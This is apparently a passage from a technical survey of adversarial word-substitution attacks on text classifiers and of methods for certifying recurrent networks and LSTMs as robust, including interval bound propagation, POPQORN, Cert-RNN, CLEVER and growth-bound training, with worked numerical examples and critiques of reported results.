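Some attacks have seemed stronger than they were because they changed what the text meant. TextFooler changed the description of a film from "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The model changed its answer from positive to negative, and a reader might do the same.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether texts altered by two attacks kept their original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those from Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack averaged 2.70. The researchers then tightened the limits on TextFooler's changes until people generally agreed that the meaning was the same, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from over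 80% to under 20%.

The models may still have been vulnerable on some of the other 80% of texts. The stricter attack used the same greedy search as TextFooler, and a genetic search found more adversarial examples when the researchers gave both searches the same limits. TextFooler had earlier seemed better than the genetic attack because it allowed looser substitutions.

An adversarial example can also remain valid when its meaning changes. If a review remains hostile, "positive" is the wrong answer even if some details have changed. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested this in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* by asking 378 people to judge texts from nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers. People gave the original label to 88.78% of unaltered texts and 71.86% of adversarial ones, so the attacks changed the sentiment of a substantial minority.

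People chose the original label only 55.4% of the time for BAE and CLARE, which is little better than guessing, but 85.9% of the time for TextFooler and 84.2% for a faster version of the genetic attack. The last two rates did not differ significantly from the rate for unaltered texts. TextFooler's examples therefore often count as model errors in judging sentiment, even though many would be poor paraphrases.

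Participants also identified 60.3% of the adversarial texts as computer-altered. This matters if the attacker needs to deceive a human reader, as in a phishing email, but not if the text only has to pass an automatic filter.

### What a good evaluation needs

Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the complete system, including any step that alters the input, with a loss that measures progress towards an error. The evaluator should run the attack until more steps stop helping, repeat it from different starting points, and then try a different kind of search, because close variants of the first attack are likely to fail on the same inputs. No standard collection of attacks is enough, because each defence needs an attack adapted to it.

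For text, evaluators can also test the attack itself. On short texts with few allowed changes, they can check every version and measure what share of the fragile texts the attack finds. A low share gives reason to distrust the attack's failures on longer texts, though a high share does not guarantee that it will search larger sets equally well. Evaluators should also include attacks that the defender did not train on and synonym lists that the defender has not seen.

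Attacks should be compared under the same limits on substitutions, or an attack with looser limits will seem to have a better search method. People should check a sample of the successful examples. Morris and colleagues suggest asking them directly whether the meaning has survived, because two sentences can seem similar even when they differ by one crucial word. For a classifier, the evaluator should also ask whether the correct label has changed.

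Researchers should publish the code for their attacks as well as their defences, and describe the attempts that failed. Tramèr and colleagues could obtain the code for all 13 defences, but they had to rebuild the attack on the speech detector before they could tell whether its failure was evidence that the detector was robust.

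## How can the robustness of an LSTM be proved?

A proof of robustness has to cover every allowed version of an input, which together form the perturbation set. The usual approach is to compute a region guaranteed to contain every output the model can produce on that set. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the region, the set contains no adversarial example.

The region may be larger than it needs to be. Suppose a model has two classes, and the correct class leads by between 0.2 and 0.9 over the whole perturbation set. A calculation that places the lead between 0.1 and 1.2 proves robustness. A rougher one that places it between −0.1 and 1.5 is also correct but doesn't prove robustness, because a negative lead would mean the wrong class wins.

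### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to produce such proofs. It is sound if everything it certifies is robust, and complete if it certifies everything that is robust. Either property is easy to get alone, since a program that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies every input is complete.

Reluplex is both sound and complete, but only for networks of ReLUs. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen et al., 2025) contrasts exact methods like this with approximate ones, which have become more popular since about 2018 because they can handle larger networks. Nobody knows whether an exact algorithm exists for LSTMs, so the LSTM verifiers described here are sound but incomplete. When one of them cannot certify an input, either the input has an adversarial version or the verifier's approximation was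 too rough.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network. It starts with limits on the inputs and works forward, computing each number's limits from those of the numbers that feed into it. Researchers had already used IBP on image models when Jia and colleagues extended it to word substitutions and LSTMs.

For text, the input limits come from the lists of substitutes. Let $\phi(w)_j$ be entry $j$ of the embedding of word $w$. The limits for that entry at position $i$ are the smallest and largest values among the allowed words:

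$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j$$

Suppose embeddings had only two entries, with "terrible" at (0.2, 0.9), "horrific" at (0.4, 0.6) and "horrifying" at (0.5, 0.8). The first entry lies between 0.2 and 0.5 and the second between 0.6 and 0.9. These limits form a box that contains all three words, but also points such as (0.2, 0.6) that match no word. If the network is wrong at such a point, IBP cannot issue a certificate, even if the network is right for all three words.

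Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by passing each embedding through a small trainable layer before drawing the box. Training can then move words and their substitutes into positions that a box fits closely. The layer raised a convolutional network's certified accuracy on their development reviews from at most 52.2% to 72.5%.

An LSTM needs only three further rules.

The rule for affine layers, which multiply their inputs by weights and add a constant, uses the centre and half-width of each range. If $z = a \cdot x + b$ and every $x_j$ lies between $\ell_j$ and $u_j$, then $z$ lies between $\mu - r$ and $\mu + r$, where

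$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a \cdot (\ell + u) + b, \qquad r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|a| \cdot (u - \ell)$$

For $z = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$, with $x_1$ in [0, 1] and $x_2$ in [1, 2], the interval for $z$ has centre −2.5 and half-width 2.5, so $z$ lies in [−5, 0].

The sigmoid $\sigma$ and tanh are monotonically increasing, so applying either function to the two ends of its input range gives the two ends of its output range.

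For a product of two numbers, IBP multiplies the ends in all four combinations and takes the smallest and largest results:

$$C = \{\ell_1\ell_2,\; \ell_1u_2,\; u_1\ell_2,\; u_1u_2\}, \qquad \ell = \min C, \qquad u = \max C$$

The four corners are enough to bound the product because, when one factor is fixed, the product is a linear function of the other, so its minimum and maximum occur at the ends of that factor's range.

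### One LSTM step by hand

Consider an LSTM whose vectors each have a single entry. Its previous cell state is exactly 1. The pre-activations, which are the numbers that enter $\sigma$ or tanh, lie in [1, 2] for the forget gate, [0, 1] for the input gate, [−0.5, 0.5] for the cell gate and [0, 1] for the output gate. IBP gives these limits:

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 0.731 | 0.881 |
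| Input gate | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| Cell gate | −0.462 | 0.462 |
| Output gate | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| Forget gate × previous cell state | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Input gate × cell gate | −0.338 | 0.338 |
| New cell state | 0.393 | 1.219 |
| tanh of the new cell state | 0.374 | 0.839 |
| Hidden state | 0.187 | 0.614 |

When the input and cell gates are at the ends of their ranges, their product is −0.231, 0.231, −0.338 or 0.338, so its limits are ±0.338. Adding the limits of the two products gives the limits of the new cell state, and multiplying the output gate by the tanh of that state gives the hidden state $h$.

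Suppose the model computes the score $2h - 0.3$ and classifies a review as positive if the score is above zero. The score is then at least 2 × 0.187 − 0.3 = 0.074, so IBP certifies the answer "positive". If the score were $2h - 0.4$, its lower limit would be −0.026 and IBP could not certify anything.

Yet there may be no adversarial example, because IBP bounds each gate separately even though all four depend on the same input. Suppose the attacker controls one number $t$ between 0 and 1, and the pre-activations are $1 + t$ for the forget gate, $t$ for the input gate, $t - 0.5$ for the cell gate and $t$ for the output gate. These have the same ranges as above. IBP's lower limit for $h$ combines an input gate of 0.731, which requires $t = 1$, with an output gate of 0.5, which requires $t = 0$, so no single input can produce both. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, $h$ rises steadily from 0.231 to 0.614,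 so $2h - 0.4$ is never below 0.062 and the model is robust.

The slack also builds up from step to step. If the new cell state enters another step with the same gate ranges, the limits for the next cell state are −0.050 and 1.411, so the width of the range grows from 0.825 to 1.461. Jia and colleagues suggest this kind of build-up as a reason why IBP may give loose limits for recurrent networks.

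### Training a model to be certifiable

IBP usually cannot certify a model that someone has trained in the ordinary way. Jia and colleagues therefore included the limits in the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{z} \big[(1-\kappa)\, f(z,\theta) + \kappa\, u(z,\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $z$ is a training text with its label, $f$ is the ordinary loss, and $u$ is IBP's upper limit on the loss over all allowed substitutions. The number $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the limit counts. With $\kappa = 0.8$, a review with an ordinary loss of 0.2 and an upper limit of 1.5 contributes 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.24, and nearly all of that comes from the limit.

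IBP consists of simple arithmetic, so the usual training algorithm can compute the gradient of $u$ and adjust the weights to lower it. This training makes the model more likely to be right on every version of a text. It also favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, which makes the model's robustness easier to prove.

Jia and colleagues began training with each box shrunk to a point at the original word, then gradually enlarged it while raising $\kappa$ from 0. When they used full-sized boxes throughout, the LSTM's certified accuracy on development reviews fell from 62.5% to 43.7%. Their method took two to four times as long as ordinary training for each pass through the data. It also lowered ordinary accuracy, from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network.

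Jia and colleagues also tested whether an LSTM trained this way could still retain information over many steps. They trained it on sequences of 3 to 10 words to predict whether the first and last words were the same. The attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. IBP certified the model on all 1,000 test sequences, so it does not always fail on long chains of computation. But the task was artificial, and the training worked only after 50 passes over the data with the ordinary loss alone.

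### Linear bounds

Ko and colleagues developed POPQORN to certify LSTMs that had not been trained for certification. It replaces the fixed limits on each quantity with limits that are linear functions of the input.

For a simple recurrent network, lines are enough. If the pre-activation $v$ lies in a known range, the method finds one line that stays below the curve $\tanh(v)$ over that range and another that stays above it. An LSTM also multiplies gates, which produces terms such as $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ and $\sigma(v)z$. Bounding each factor with a line and multiplying the lines would give a quadratic expression, and the method needs linear ones. The graph of $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ is a surface over two variables, so Ko and colleagues enclose it between two planes:

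$$\alpha_L v + \beta_L z + \gamma_L \;\le\; \sigma(v)\tanh(z) \;\le\; \alpha_U v + \beta_U z + \gamma_U$$

Such planes always exist, because a horizontal plane at the surface's lowest point and another at its highest would do. Horizontal planes only give an interval, so the method looks for tilted ones that follow the surface more closely. There are simple formulas for the best lines around $\sigma$ or tanh alone, but the product's surface is neither convex nor concave. According to *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), which introduced the verifier PROVER, finding the best lower plane for this surface requires solving a problem with six variables. Ko and colleagues search for the planes by gradient descent.

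The method then works backwards from the output. Take the lower bound on the score of one class:

1. Write the score as a weighted sum of the entries of the last hidden state.
2. Replace each entry, which is an output gate times the tanh of a cell state, with a plane. If its weight is positive, use the lower plane. If the weight is negative, use the upper plane, because a larger entry then lowers the score.
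3. Write each cell state as the sum of its two gate products, and replace these with planes in the same way.
4. Replace the pre-activations with their exact formulas, which are already linear in the current frame and the previous hidden state.
5. Repeat for the previous frame, until only the input frames and the known starting state remain.

The planes depend on the ranges of the pre-activations and cell states, so the method has to find these ranges first. It bounds each intermediate quantity much as it bounds the output, starting with the earliest frame.

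The step that IBP could not certify shows what this achieves. Write $v_f$, $v_i$, $v_g$ and $v_o$ for the pre-activations of the forget, input, cell and output gates, and $c$ for the new cell state. These lower bounds hold over the ranges given earlier:

| Term | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| $\sigma(v_o)\tanh(c)$ | $0.086v_o + 0.28c + 0.076$ |
| $\sigma(v_f) \times 1$ | $0.149v_f + 0.582$ |
| $\sigma(v_i)\tanh(v_g)$ | $-0.11v_i + 0.4v_g - 0.035$ |

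Substituting the first bound into the score gives

$$2h - 0.4 \;\ge\; 0.172v_o + 0.56c - 0.248$$

and substituting the other two for the parts of $c$ gives

$$2h - 0.4 \;\ge\; 0.1720v_o + 0.0834v_f - 0.0616v_i + 0.2240v_g + 0.0583$$

If each pre-activation could take its worst value separately, the right-hand side could fall to −0.032, and the proof would fail again. But the last substitution puts in their formulas, $v_f = 1 + t$, $v_i = v_o = t$ and $v_g = t - 0.5$. The terms in $t$ then combine:

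$$2h - 0.4 \;\ge\; 0.418t + 0.030$$

Since $t$ is never negative, the score is at least 0.030, which certifies the answer. The true minimum is 0.062, so the bound is still not exact.

### From a linear function to a certified radius

After the last substitution, the score of class $j$ is at least a linear function of the frames, $b + \sum_k w_k \cdot x^{(k)}$. The attacker can move each frame $x^{(k)}$ away from its original value $x_0^{(k)}$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm. Hölder's inequality gives the most that this can lower the linear function, so no search is necessary:

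$$\gamma_j^L = b + \sum_k \Big( w_k \cdot x_0^{(k)} - \varepsilon\,\|w_k\|_q \Big), \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

Suppose a frame has two entries with weights $w = (3, -4)$, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the attacker can change both entries by 0.1, so the penalty is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, it is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Under the $\ell_1$ norm, the attacker's best option is to change only the entry whose weight has the larger absolute value, so the penalty is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. If the attacker may change only one frame, the penalty $\varepsilon\|w_k\|_q$ applies to that frame alone.

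The upper bound $\gamma_i^U$ on another class's score has the same form, with a plus sign before $\varepsilon$. The model is robust at radius $\varepsilon$ if $\gamma_j^L$ is greater than $\gamma_i^U$ for every wrong class $i$. This comparison loses some precision because the two bounds can come from different inputs, one that lowers the correct score and another that raises the wrong score. For example, if the scores are $x + 1$ and $x$, with $x$ between 0 and 2, their ranges [1, 3] and [0, 2] overlap, although the first score is always 1 higher. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, avoid this by bounding the difference between the scores directly.

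Ko and colleagues use binary search to find the largest radius that the method can certify. No formula gives this radius, because the planes change with $\varepsilon$. A larger $\varepsilon$ widens the ranges, so the planes have to enclose more of each surface. They try a radius, increase it if the proof succeeds, decrease it if the proof fails, and continue with smaller and smaller changes. The result is a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion.

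For text, a ball around a word's embedding may leave out some of the word's substitutes, so the ball's radius is not directly comparable with an IBP certificate for a list of substitutes.

POPQORN requires a lot of computation for LSTMs. On a server with 16 Tesla K80 graphics processors, Ko and colleagues needed about 4 hours to certify 1,000 inputs of 4 frames, and a day for 1,000 inputs of 14 frames. That is nearly 4 minutes of one processor's time per short input and 23 minutes per longer one.

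### Cert-RNN

*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) carries a zonotope forward through the network to get larger certified radii in less time. A zonotope describes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. In the example above, $t = 0.5 + 0.5e$, where $e$ is one of these symbols. The forget gate's pre-activation is then $1.5 + 0.5e$ and the input gate's is $0.5 + 0.5e$. Because both contain the same $e$, the calculation preserves the fact that they rise and fall together and always differ by 1.

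Affine layers keep this description exact. For curved functions, Cert-RNN encloses the function between two parallel lines or planes and adds a new symbol to cover the gap between them, so a narrower gap means less error. For tanh, it gives both lines the slope of the straight line joining the ends of the curve and places them just far enough apart to enclose the curve. If the input ranges from −4 to 0, the gap is 0.54. DeepZ, an earlier zonotope method, uses the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends, which leaves a gap of 0.99 over the same range.

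Cert-RNN treats $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ as a single function, with formulas for nine cases that depend on the signs of the limits. It is much faster than POPQORN because these formulas replace the search for planes. Du and colleagues also tested a simpler version, Cert-RNN-Pre, which bounds the sigmoid, the tanh and their product one after another and so adds three errors instead of one.

They compared the methods on models that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST sequence dataset, letting the attacker change one frame at a time. The table shows the average certified $\ell_\infty$ radius and the running time for models with 32 hidden units:

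| Model | POPQORN radius | Cert-RNN-Pre radius | Cert-RNN radius | POPQORN minutes | Cert-RNN minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, 2 frames | 0.0084 | not reported | 0.0157 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| LSTM, 1 frame | 0.0152 | 0.0132 | 0.0187 | 46.78 | 2.66 |
| LSTM, 2 frames | 0.0147 | 0.0132 | 0.0176 | 150.00 | 8.42 |
| LSTM, 4 frames | 0.0093 | 0.0071 | 0.0095 | 551.70 | 29.24 |
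| LSTM, 7 frames | 0.0054 | 0.0031 | 0.0056 | 1,522.77 | 90.99 |

Du and colleagues emphasise that Cert-RNN's radius was on average 1.86 times as large as POPQORN's, but that figure comes from a simple recurrent network with no gates. On the nine LSTMs they tested, Cert-RNN's radius was only 2% to 29% larger. Its advantage in speed was much greater, at about 17 times for the 7-frame LSTM. POPQORN was faster on the simple network, partly because its program ran in parallel.

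"Cert-RNN" attributes its larger radii to the links that zonotopes preserve between variables, and describes POPQORN as interval arithmetic that loses these links. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. POPQORN's linear functions also record how each quantity depends on the input, and Cert-RNN-Pre, which also uses zonotopes, certified a smaller radius than POPQORN on all nine LSTMs. How closely the planes fit the gate products seems to matter at least as much.

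Cert-RNN is still slow on real text. For LSTMs with 32 hidden units, Du and colleagues report that it took about 41 hours on short film reviews and nearly seven days on web addresses read character by character. They did not complete these tests with POPQORN, which took more than 24 hours to certify a single word.

The binary search in Cert-RNN starts at a radius of 0.5 and makes 12 checks for each frame. As published, the algorithm adjusts the radius once more after the last check, so it returns a value about 0.0001 above the largest radius that passed. A strict proof should use the largest radius that passed instead.

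### What a small certified radius means

The radius that Cert-RNN certifies falls from 0.0187 for the LSTM with one frame to 0.0056 for the LSTM with seven. Du and colleagues conclude that LSTMs with fewer steps are more robust. But the certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so the longer LSTM may be just as robust but harder to certify, since errors in the planes build up over more steps. They suggest such a build-up as the reason LSTMs get smaller radii than simple recurrent networks.

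The same caution applies when researchers use certificates to compare defences. Du and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.0205 for a toxic-comment detector trained without a defence, 0.0238 after adversarial training with PGD, and 0.0416 after training with IBP. The IBP-trained network has the strongest proven guarantee, but IBP training also makes a network easier to certify, so the adversarially trained network might be robust at larger radii than Cert-RNN could prove.

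### Tightening a bound that fails

If a verifier cannot certify an input, a better choice of planes may help. PROVER chooses the upper and lower planes separately, keeping each as close as possible to the surface at a set of sampled points. Lin and colleagues choose both together, minimising a combination of the volume and surface area of the space between them. On one small LSTM that classified images split into four frames, their method raised the share of certified inputs from 45% to 83% for the same model, images and radius. If both verifiers are sound, PROVER failed to certify at least 38% of the images even though the model was robust on them.

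A plane that stays below the surface at every sampled point may still cut through it between those points, and a proof based on that plane would be invalid. To be sound, the verifier has to check for such crossings and shift the plane until there are none.

A verifier can also split a range and prove each part separately. In the worked example, plain IBP could not prove that the score $2h - 0.4$ is positive for all $t$ between 0 and 1. After a split at $t = 0.5$, IBP gives a lower limit of 0.016 for the lower half and 0.439 for the upper half. Both limits are positive and the two halves cover every allowed input, so together they certify the answer.

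Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, apply this idea to simple recurrent networks. They start from POPQORN's bounds and look for pre-activations whose range includes both negative and positive values. Splitting such a range at zero makes a ReLU exactly linear in each half and tightens the lines that bound tanh. Splits in early frames are especially useful because they also narrow the ranges in all later frames. But each split can double the number of cases, so 20 splits could produce about a million. Their method therefore estimates which pre-activations most affect the correct class's score, splits only those, and returns "unknown" if it reaches a set depth without a proof.

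Shi and colleagues extended splitting to LSTMs, where zero is often not the best place to split. Before verifying any inputs, they work out good splitting points for each kind of function and store them in a table. They also account for how one split can affect several functions. For instance, splitting the range of a cell state tightens the bounds on both its product with the next forget gate and its tanh. Their program keeps splitting until it has certified every part or runs out of time.

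## How far apart are certified bounds and the best attacks?

The minimum adversarial distortion of an input lies between the largest radius that a verifier can certify and the smallest change that an attack has found. Ko and colleagues measured both for 12 recurrent networks that recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. Each network reads an image as a sequence of 4, 7 or 14 frames. They computed the certified radii with POPQORN. Their attack, adapted from Carlini and Wagner's work on image classifiers, first looks for any change that causes an error and then tries to shrink it.

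A certified radius can be compared with an attack's score if both are distances per frame. A certified radius of $\varepsilon$ means that the answer stays the same even if the attacker moves every frame by up to $\varepsilon$. Ko and colleagues score an adversarial example by its largest change to any single frame. If an example scores 0.25, no frame has moved by more than 0.25, so no sound verifier could certify a radius of 0.25 for that image.

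These are the averages for LSTMs with 32 hidden units:

| Norm | Frames | Certified | Attack | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 12.6 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$ | 4 | 0.2321 | 1.3321 | 5.7 |
| $\ell_2$ | 7 | 0.1400 | 1.0733 | 7.7 |
| $\ell_2$ | 14 | 0.0593 | 0.9088 | 15.3 |
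| $\ell_1$ | 4 | 1.1913 | 4.9689 | 4.2 |
| $\ell_1$ | 7 | 0.5680 | 3.2309 | 5.7 |
| $\ell_1$ | 14 | 0.1805 | 2.0035 | 11.1 |

On a typical image, the 4-frame LSTM provably withstands changes of about 0.02 to every pixel, but the attack needs changes of about 0.25 to succeed. If an attacker can change each pixel by 0.1, neither figure shows whether the model is robust.

### Why the gap grows with length

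The $\ell_\infty$ rows are the easiest to compare across lengths because $\ell_\infty$ measures the largest change to any pixel, so a limit on each frame is also the limit on the whole image. Under the other norms, the same limit per frame allows a larger total change when there are more frames.

When the input length increased from 4 to 14 frames, the certified $\ell_\infty$ radius fell by half, while the perturbation needed for the attack to succeed grew by about a quarter. A looser bound is a more likely explanation than a more fragile model, although the attack may also have become less effective on longer sequences.

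The main reason is probably that errors in the planes build up from step to step, which Lin and Hong identify as a general difficulty in verifying recurrent networks. In these three LSTMs, the ratio between the attack and the certificate grew by roughly 10% per added frame, which would double it every seven or eight frames. Three networks are too few to establish a rate, but if errors compounded like this over a film review of several hundred words, the certificate would cover only very small perturbations.

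The gates do not seem to be the main cause of this growth. In simple recurrent networks with 32 hidden units and no gates, the $\ell_\infty$ ratio also rose, from about 13 at 4 frames to 35 at 14 frames.

Loose bounds can also distort comparisons within a single sequence. Ko and colleagues studied LSTMs that read a digit as a series of pen movements, and certified one movement at a time. Later movements tended to have larger certified radii, which the researchers attributed to their smaller effect on the digit's shape. But a change to an early movement passes through more steps, and so more approximations, before it reaches the output. Early movements might have smaller radii for that reason alone.

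The same caution applies to Ko and colleagues' test on questions, where they treated the words with the smallest radii as the most sensitive. The results were plausible, since "mountain" was among the three most sensitive words in a question about a location, but the only check was against human intuition.

### CLEVER: an estimate between the two

CLEVER, the method by Weng and colleagues, starts from a valid proof. Let $g(x)$ be the lead of the model's answer over another class, and let $L$ be the steepest slope of $g$ anywhere in a ball around the input $x_0$. The lead cannot reach zero within a distance of

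$$\frac{g(x_0)}{L}, \qquad L = \max_x \|\nabla g(x)\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

as long as that distance stays inside the ball. If the lead is 2 and the slope never exceeds 4, the attacker has to move the input by at least 0.5. Taking the smallest such distance over all the other classes gives a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion.

$L$ is hard to find. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a valid value, but it is often so large that the bound is almost useless. CLEVER instead estimates $L$ from gradients computed at random points near the input. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), it fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a highest possible value, to the largest of these gradients and uses that highest value as the estimate.

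If the sample misses a steep region, the estimate of $L$ is too low and the resulting distance is too high. Suppose the lead is 2 and the slope is 4 almost everywhere, but 20 in a narrow strip between distances 0.25 and 0.30. The lead falls by 1 before the strip and by another 1 within it, reaching zero at 0.30. A sample that missed the strip would give a score of 2/4 = 0.5. In one dimension, random points would soon hit such a strip, but in hundreds of dimensions it may occupy a tiny share of the ball. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) cites Ian Goodfellow's objection that CLEVER only approximates the lower bound statistically and is therefore not sound.

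Ko and colleagues adapted the score to sequences by estimating the steepest slope $L_t$ for each frame $t$ and dividing the lead by the sum of these slopes. This version, CLEVER-RNN, also gives a distance per frame, so it can stand beside the other two figures. Under the $\ell_1$ norm, its average was higher than the attack's for five of the 12 networks:

| Network | Certified | CLEVER-RNN | Attack |
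|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 7 frames, 32 units | 0.4492 | 3.2046 | 2.9425 |
| Simple, 7 frames, 64 units | 0.4499 | 3.5476 | 3.4262 |
| Simple, 14 frames, 32 units | 0.1459 | 1.9323 | 1.6339 |
| Simple, 14 frames, 64 units | 0.1578 | 2.6018 | 2.1149 |
| LSTM, 14 frames, 32 units | 0.1805 | 2.4880 | 2.0035 |

A valid lower bound is never larger than the attack's change on any image, so its average over the same images cannot be larger either. CLEVER-RNN's average was larger, so on some images an adversarial example must have existed within the distance it gave. This may be because an $\ell_1$ attacker can put the whole allowed change into one pixel, whereas random points in an $\ell_1$ ball nearly always spread it thinly over many pixels.

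For the other seven networks, and under the other norms, the average score was below the attack's average change. Those scores may still be invalid as lower bounds, because the smallest change that fools the network could be lower than both. Weng and colleagues supported CLEVER partly by showing that its scores agreed with the size of the changes found by strong attacks, but those sizes are only upper bounds on the smallest change. If an attack's changes were ten times larger than necessary, a correct lower bound would be at most a tenth of their size.

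CLEVER is still useful as a quick estimate because it works on any classifier with computable gradients, including image networks too large for most verifiers.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

For word substitutions, Jia and colleagues measured the gap as a share of test examples instead of a distance. They used 1,000 film reviews and all 9,824 sentence pairs in the test set of an entailment task, where the attacker could change only the second sentence. The entailment model in the table uses attention, which compares words across the two sentences. The last column gives the share of examples that the model classified correctly under the genetic attack but that IBP could not certify.

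| Model | Training | Under attack | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, LSTM | Ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| Reviews, LSTM | Random substitutions | 33.0% | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| Reviews, LSTM | Certified | 64.7% | 63.0% | 1.7% |
| Reviews, convolutional | Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% | 0.8% |
| Entailment, attention | Ordinary | 40.3% | 1.4% | 38.9% |
| Entailment, attention | Random substitutions | 70.8% | 1.4% | 69.4% |
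| Entailment, attention | Certified | 73.7% | 72.4% | 1.3% |

Even without a certificate, the attack proves that the ordinary LSTM is robust on at most 6.9% of the reviews.

The entailment model trained with random substitutions is the hardest to judge. Its accuracy under attack was 70.8%, close to the 73.7% of the model with certified training, but IBP certified only 1.4% of its answers. For about 6,800 sentence pairs, the attack failed and IBP could not certify the answer, so the model may be robust on nearly all of them or on none.

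Some evidence suggests that the attack's figure is closer to the truth. When Huang and colleagues checked every allowed synonym substitution in short review sentences, HotFlip's result was within about two percentage points of the true robust accuracy. But they used a different attack on different models, so this is only weak evidence about the entailment model.

### The price of certified training

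Certified training lowered the accuracy of Jia and colleagues' convolutional network on unaltered film reviews by 8 points. It also lowered the accuracy of a simpler entailment model, which adds up word vectors, from 83% to 79%.

Whether certified training is worth the lost accuracy on ordinary reviews depends on how often attacks happen. Under the genetic attack, the convolutional network's accuracy was 7.9% with ordinary training and 75.0% with certified training. If every error matters equally, certified training produces fewer errors overall when more than about 11% of reviews come from attackers.

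Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, report a larger drop in accuracy for LSTMs that read text in both directions. IBP training lowered these models' accuracy from 89.1% to 77.6% on film reviews, and from 74.7% to 54.3% on sorting Yahoo! Answers questions into ten topics.

Part of the problem is that the certified models do not fit their training data well. Jia and colleagues' convolutional network reached only 86% accuracy on its training reviews, less than the ordinary network achieved on reviews it had never seen. Making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that a tighter way of computing the limits might help. This seems reasonable, because IBP's boxes contain points that match no word, so the training may be sacrificing accuracy to prevent errors that no attacker could cause.

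Once training is over, IBP is cheap to use, taking seconds where the genetic attack takes hours.

### Growth-bound methods

Bouri and Saoud wanted robustness to word substitutions without so much loss of accuracy. Their method limits how steeply a model's outputs can change. A growth bound matrix $M$ has an entry for each output $F_i$ and each input number $x_j$, and that entry is at least as large as the steepest slope of $F_i$ with respect to $x_j$ over the whole range of inputs. A change $\delta$ can therefore move the output by only a limited amount:

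$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|$$

If the matrix entries for two input numbers are 2 and 0.5, and the attacker changes those inputs by 0.1 and 0.4, the output moves by at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. CLEVER samples slopes, whereas Bouri and Saoud calculate limits on them. During training, they add the sum of all the entries to the loss, which favours models with gentler slopes. They work out the matrix for LSTMs, convolutional networks and S4, a newer model that updates its memory by linear rules.

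Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limit curvature, which is how quickly the slopes themselves change. They derived the limits for LSTMs and convolutional networks. With $T_{ijk}$ as a limit on the second derivatives, their bound is

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

They present this as a route to tighter certificates, but for any given model it cannot be tighter than the earlier bound, because the first sum is already a valid limit and the second is never negative. Curvature would help if the first sum used the actual slope at the original input. Suppose a model has one input number, the slope is 1 at the original input and at most 2 anywhere, the second derivative is at most 3, and the input changes by 0.1. The first sum alone gives a limit of 0.2, and adding the second, which accounts for curvature,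 raises it to 0.215. Using the actual slope would give 0.1 + 0.015 = 0.115. Training against curvature may still make a model more robust, even if this formula does not prove it.

The results for two-directional LSTMs on film reviews look strong beside IBP training:

| Training | Accuracy on originals | Under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 77.6% | 67.8% | not reported |
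| Growth bound matrix | 89.6% | 77.8% | not reported |
| S-GBT | 88.4% | 85.6% of those first classified correctly | not reported |

The gap for the growth-bound models is unknown because their certified accuracies are missing. Bouri and Saoud report 84.3% accuracy on film reviews, and Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, both under PSO, an attack that searches for harmful combinations of substitutes. Both papers call these figures certified robust accuracy, but they measure accuracy against only one attack and so give no lower bound on robust accuracy.

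The 90.7% also leaves out every text that the model, a convolutional network, misclassified before the attack. The model classified only 63.3% of the original texts correctly, so it remained correct under attack on about 57% of all texts. The reported figure for the growth bound matrix is 67.3%. If that figure counts all texts, as Bouri and Saoud's description suggests, adding the curvature term made the result about 10 points worse, not 23.4 points better as reported.

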